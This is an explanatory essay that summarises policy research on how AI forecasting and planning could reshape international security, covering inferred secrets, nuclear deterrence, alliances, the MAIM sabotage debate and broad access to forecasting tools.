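The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with senior American security experts to examine how AI could change relations between countries. One way is by changing how well a government understands its rivals. Much of that understanding depends on secrets, which Pruet and colleagues divide into two kinds.

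Social secrets are facts about people, such as what ministers said in a meeting about war plans. An AI system might infer some of them from public behaviour. Pruet and colleagues suggest that, in an extreme case, it could approximate a private discussion well even if nobody had leaked or spied on it. Technological secrets are facts about the physical world or mathematics. For example, the British agency GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography years before other researchers published it. A sufficiently capable AI could rediscover such a secret without stealing anything, perhaps in a small data centre where rivals would be unlikely to notice.

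Pruet and colleagues present these as possibilities, and it is still hard for AI to infer a government's intentions from public evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 mistook a Nigerian union's bargaining position for a firm plan to strike. Newer models may do better, but ministers planning a war would try much harder than a union to hide what they intend.

Better understanding of rivals doesn't always make war less likely. It can keep a government from fearing an attack that isn't coming or missing one that is, but a government that understands its rivals very well might start a war because it is confident of winning.

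A modest improvement in planning could also have a sudden effect. Pruet and colleagues describe "traps", moves that look attractive until someone thinks far enough ahead. Suppose a government is considering an arms agreement that will leave it helpless after seven further decisions. A planner that can reliably look five or six decisions ahead will accept the agreement, but one that can look seven ahead will reject it. A state with deeper planning could therefore set traps that its rival couldn't see.

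Such traps are common in chess, where both players can see the whole board and the rules never change. Politics may be too unpredictable for anyone to plan seven decisions ahead reliably, and a victim who notices the trap halfway through may be able to get out. Traps are most dangerous when the early steps are hard to reverse, as when a country destroys weapons that would take years to rebuild.

### Nuclear forces and alliances

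A firm or state can predict what a rival will do and still be unable to stop it. If a country would certainly respond to an attack with nuclear weapons, a perfect forecast of its response would only be a reason not to attack.

To avoid retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy or block almost every weapon. A single missile submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. Suppose the target has eight of them at sea, and the attacker has a 90% chance of sinking each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker will sink all eight only 43% of the time. With a 99% chance of sinking each one, that rises to 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that at least one submarine survives.

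Foresight doesn't help much in finding submarines if their captains choose routes at random. Missiles on trucks may be easier to find, because they need roads, fuel and crews. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told Pruet and colleagues that patterns in how American forces operate could help enemies find them. An army can vary its habits, but that costs money and makes supply harder.

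Pruet and colleagues are more concerned that AI could speed up research on sensors. In their hypothetical, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The next decade would then bring roughly a century of progress at the old rate, while navies would still be using submarines designed on the assumption that sensing would improve much more slowly. A country that found every submarine this way would owe its advantage to scientific research, and might need only ordinary strategic skill to use it.

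Foresight could be more useful in disputes that stop short of nuclear war. A government that knew exactly how much its rival would concede rather than fight could demand that much every time. But leaders don't always know their own limits until a crisis comes, and a rival that noticed the pattern could start refusing small demands to make itself harder to predict.

Other countries can also unite against a leader, which may then lose even if it could beat any one of them alone. Kokotajlo illustrates this with chess ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guesses that Germany was about 400 points stronger than Poland in 1939, but that in 1941 the Axis powers were about 300 points weaker than the rest of the world combined. By the same formula, the Axis would have had about a 15% chance of winning.

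A skilled forecaster might be able to identify an alliance's least committed member and offer it a separate deal. The other members could try to predict which member that would be and make it a better offer first. Kokotajlo thinks alliances to share AI research would be hard to form, because progress depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. Sharing forecasts should be easier, since allies need to exchange only probabilities and reasons, not their research.

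### Sabotage and the fear of falling behind

Rivals could also attack an AI project before its lead became decisive. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that states will threaten to sabotage any project that might let a rival dominate them. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state could secretly spoil a new model's training or bomb the project's data centre.

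Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these threats are realistic. The largest data centres give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground, most laboratories have weak security, and powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. A country could protect its projects from these threats, but doing so would slow its research.

Critics doubt that the threats would keep the peace. In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja discuss several objections:

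- Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and his co-author Oscar Delaney question whether any state could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart.
- Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, think poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. They also doubt that the threat would deter anyone, because a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed.
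- Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, warns that states can't see each other's progress well enough.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies the related assumption that there is some level of progress at which others can still notice a project and stop it in time.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the charge that their proposal creates dangers by arguing that any race to superintelligence would create the same ones, and that inspections and clearer warnings would reduce them. They would count an intelligence recursion among the activities that justify sabotage. Their response answers the charge well, but it doesn't solve the problem of seeing what a rival is doing.

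A lead in forecasting alone would be especially hard for rivals to detect. They can photograph a giant data centre from space, but a scaffold is only software, and its owner's successes might look like luck. Sabotage is therefore a better defence against a project racing to build superintelligence than against a government that has quietly become better at predicting its neighbours.

This invisibility could also lead a state to attack a rival that has no real advantage. Pruet and colleagues describe a country that is permanently behind in AI and must decide whether to attack the leader's AI projects or wait. It has little reason to attack if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, but more if they could arrive suddenly and be decisive, because waiting might then mean losing everything.

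To put made-up numbers on the choice, suppose that attacking now would cost the weaker country 20, and that it would lose 100 if the leader gained a decisive advantage. Let p be its estimate of the chance that this will happen if it waits. It has a reason to attack if

100p > 20, or p > 0.2.

If a weaker country thinks there is a 30% chance that the leader's forecasts will soon be decisive, it has a reason to attack, even if those forecasts are no better than anyone else's. The leader can't easily reassure it, because nobody can show an inspector that a secret program doesn't exist. Boasts by politicians or AI companies could make the fear worse.

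Pruet and colleagues argue that a country is less likely to strike early if it believes it has time to develop a response. Evidence that rivals usually catch up within a few months might therefore make the world safer, if governments believed it applied to secret systems as well as public ones. Better forecasts of AI progress would also help, but forecasters have done badly at predicting it.

The firm or state in the lead can also overestimate its forecasting ability. A president who wrongly believed that an AI adviser could predict every enemy response might start a war that a more skeptical president would have avoided.

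### Giving everyone better forecasts

One remedy is to make forecasting tools so widely available that nobody gets far ahead. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes three such tools:

- "Ambient superforecasting" would work like a search engine. A user asks an ordinary question, such as how good British AI will be in two years. The system turns it into several precise questions, forecasts each one, and explains how they might differ from what the user meant.
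- "Scenario planning on tap" would let a user describe a situation and a possible action. The system would play out the consequences hundreds of times, with AI taking the part of each important person or group, then report the main outcomes and turning points.
- "Automated OSINT" would use open-source intelligence, meaning publicly available information, to investigate a news story and suggest what the people in it stand to gain.

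Forethought thinks basic versions of all three are already possible. Forecasting should improve fastest, because developers can check the answers. Scenario planning is harder to test, because a convincing story about 2030 can be wrong and nobody can check it until then.

Wide access to forecasting tools could help people make better decisions and reduce the danger of a decisive advantage. Large organisations and intelligence agencies can already afford analysis that the public can't. If journalists, legislators and small countries had similar tools, it would be harder to exploit their ignorance or mislead them.

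The tools would also help attackers, who could use them to plan crimes or manipulate people, and Forethought calls them "double-edged swords". If more computing power keeps buying better forecasts, the richest users could still outmanoeuvre everyone else. People with private information would also keep their advantage, and some would release facts selectively to mislead the automated analysts. Forethought's best guess is that the tools would do more good than harm, but it says this judgement is worth revisiting.

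Wide access to good forecasts tends to favour the side that already has more force. With perfect foreknowledge, 60 attackers could outnumber a 100-unit army at the point of attack if the army had sent only half its units there. With the same foreknowledge, the army could send all 100. This helps a democratic government defend itself against a small group of plotters, but it also helps a dictator's police stop a protest movement that relies on surprise.

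Withholding the tools would also be risky because governments and AI laboratories would still have them, and Forethought's earlier work on coups identifies people in those positions as the most likely to seize power. Open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading ones, so restrictions would do little to stop a determined attacker from building a good forecaster. Policy could have more effect on who gets access to unreleased models and large amounts of computing power.

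Organisations don't always adopt a tool as soon as it is available. Forethought points out that somebody inside an organisation usually has to risk their reputation to get a new tool adopted. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. If two governments could buy the same forecasting tool on the same day, but one used it at once and the other took three years to trust it, the first would have a three-year lead in practice.
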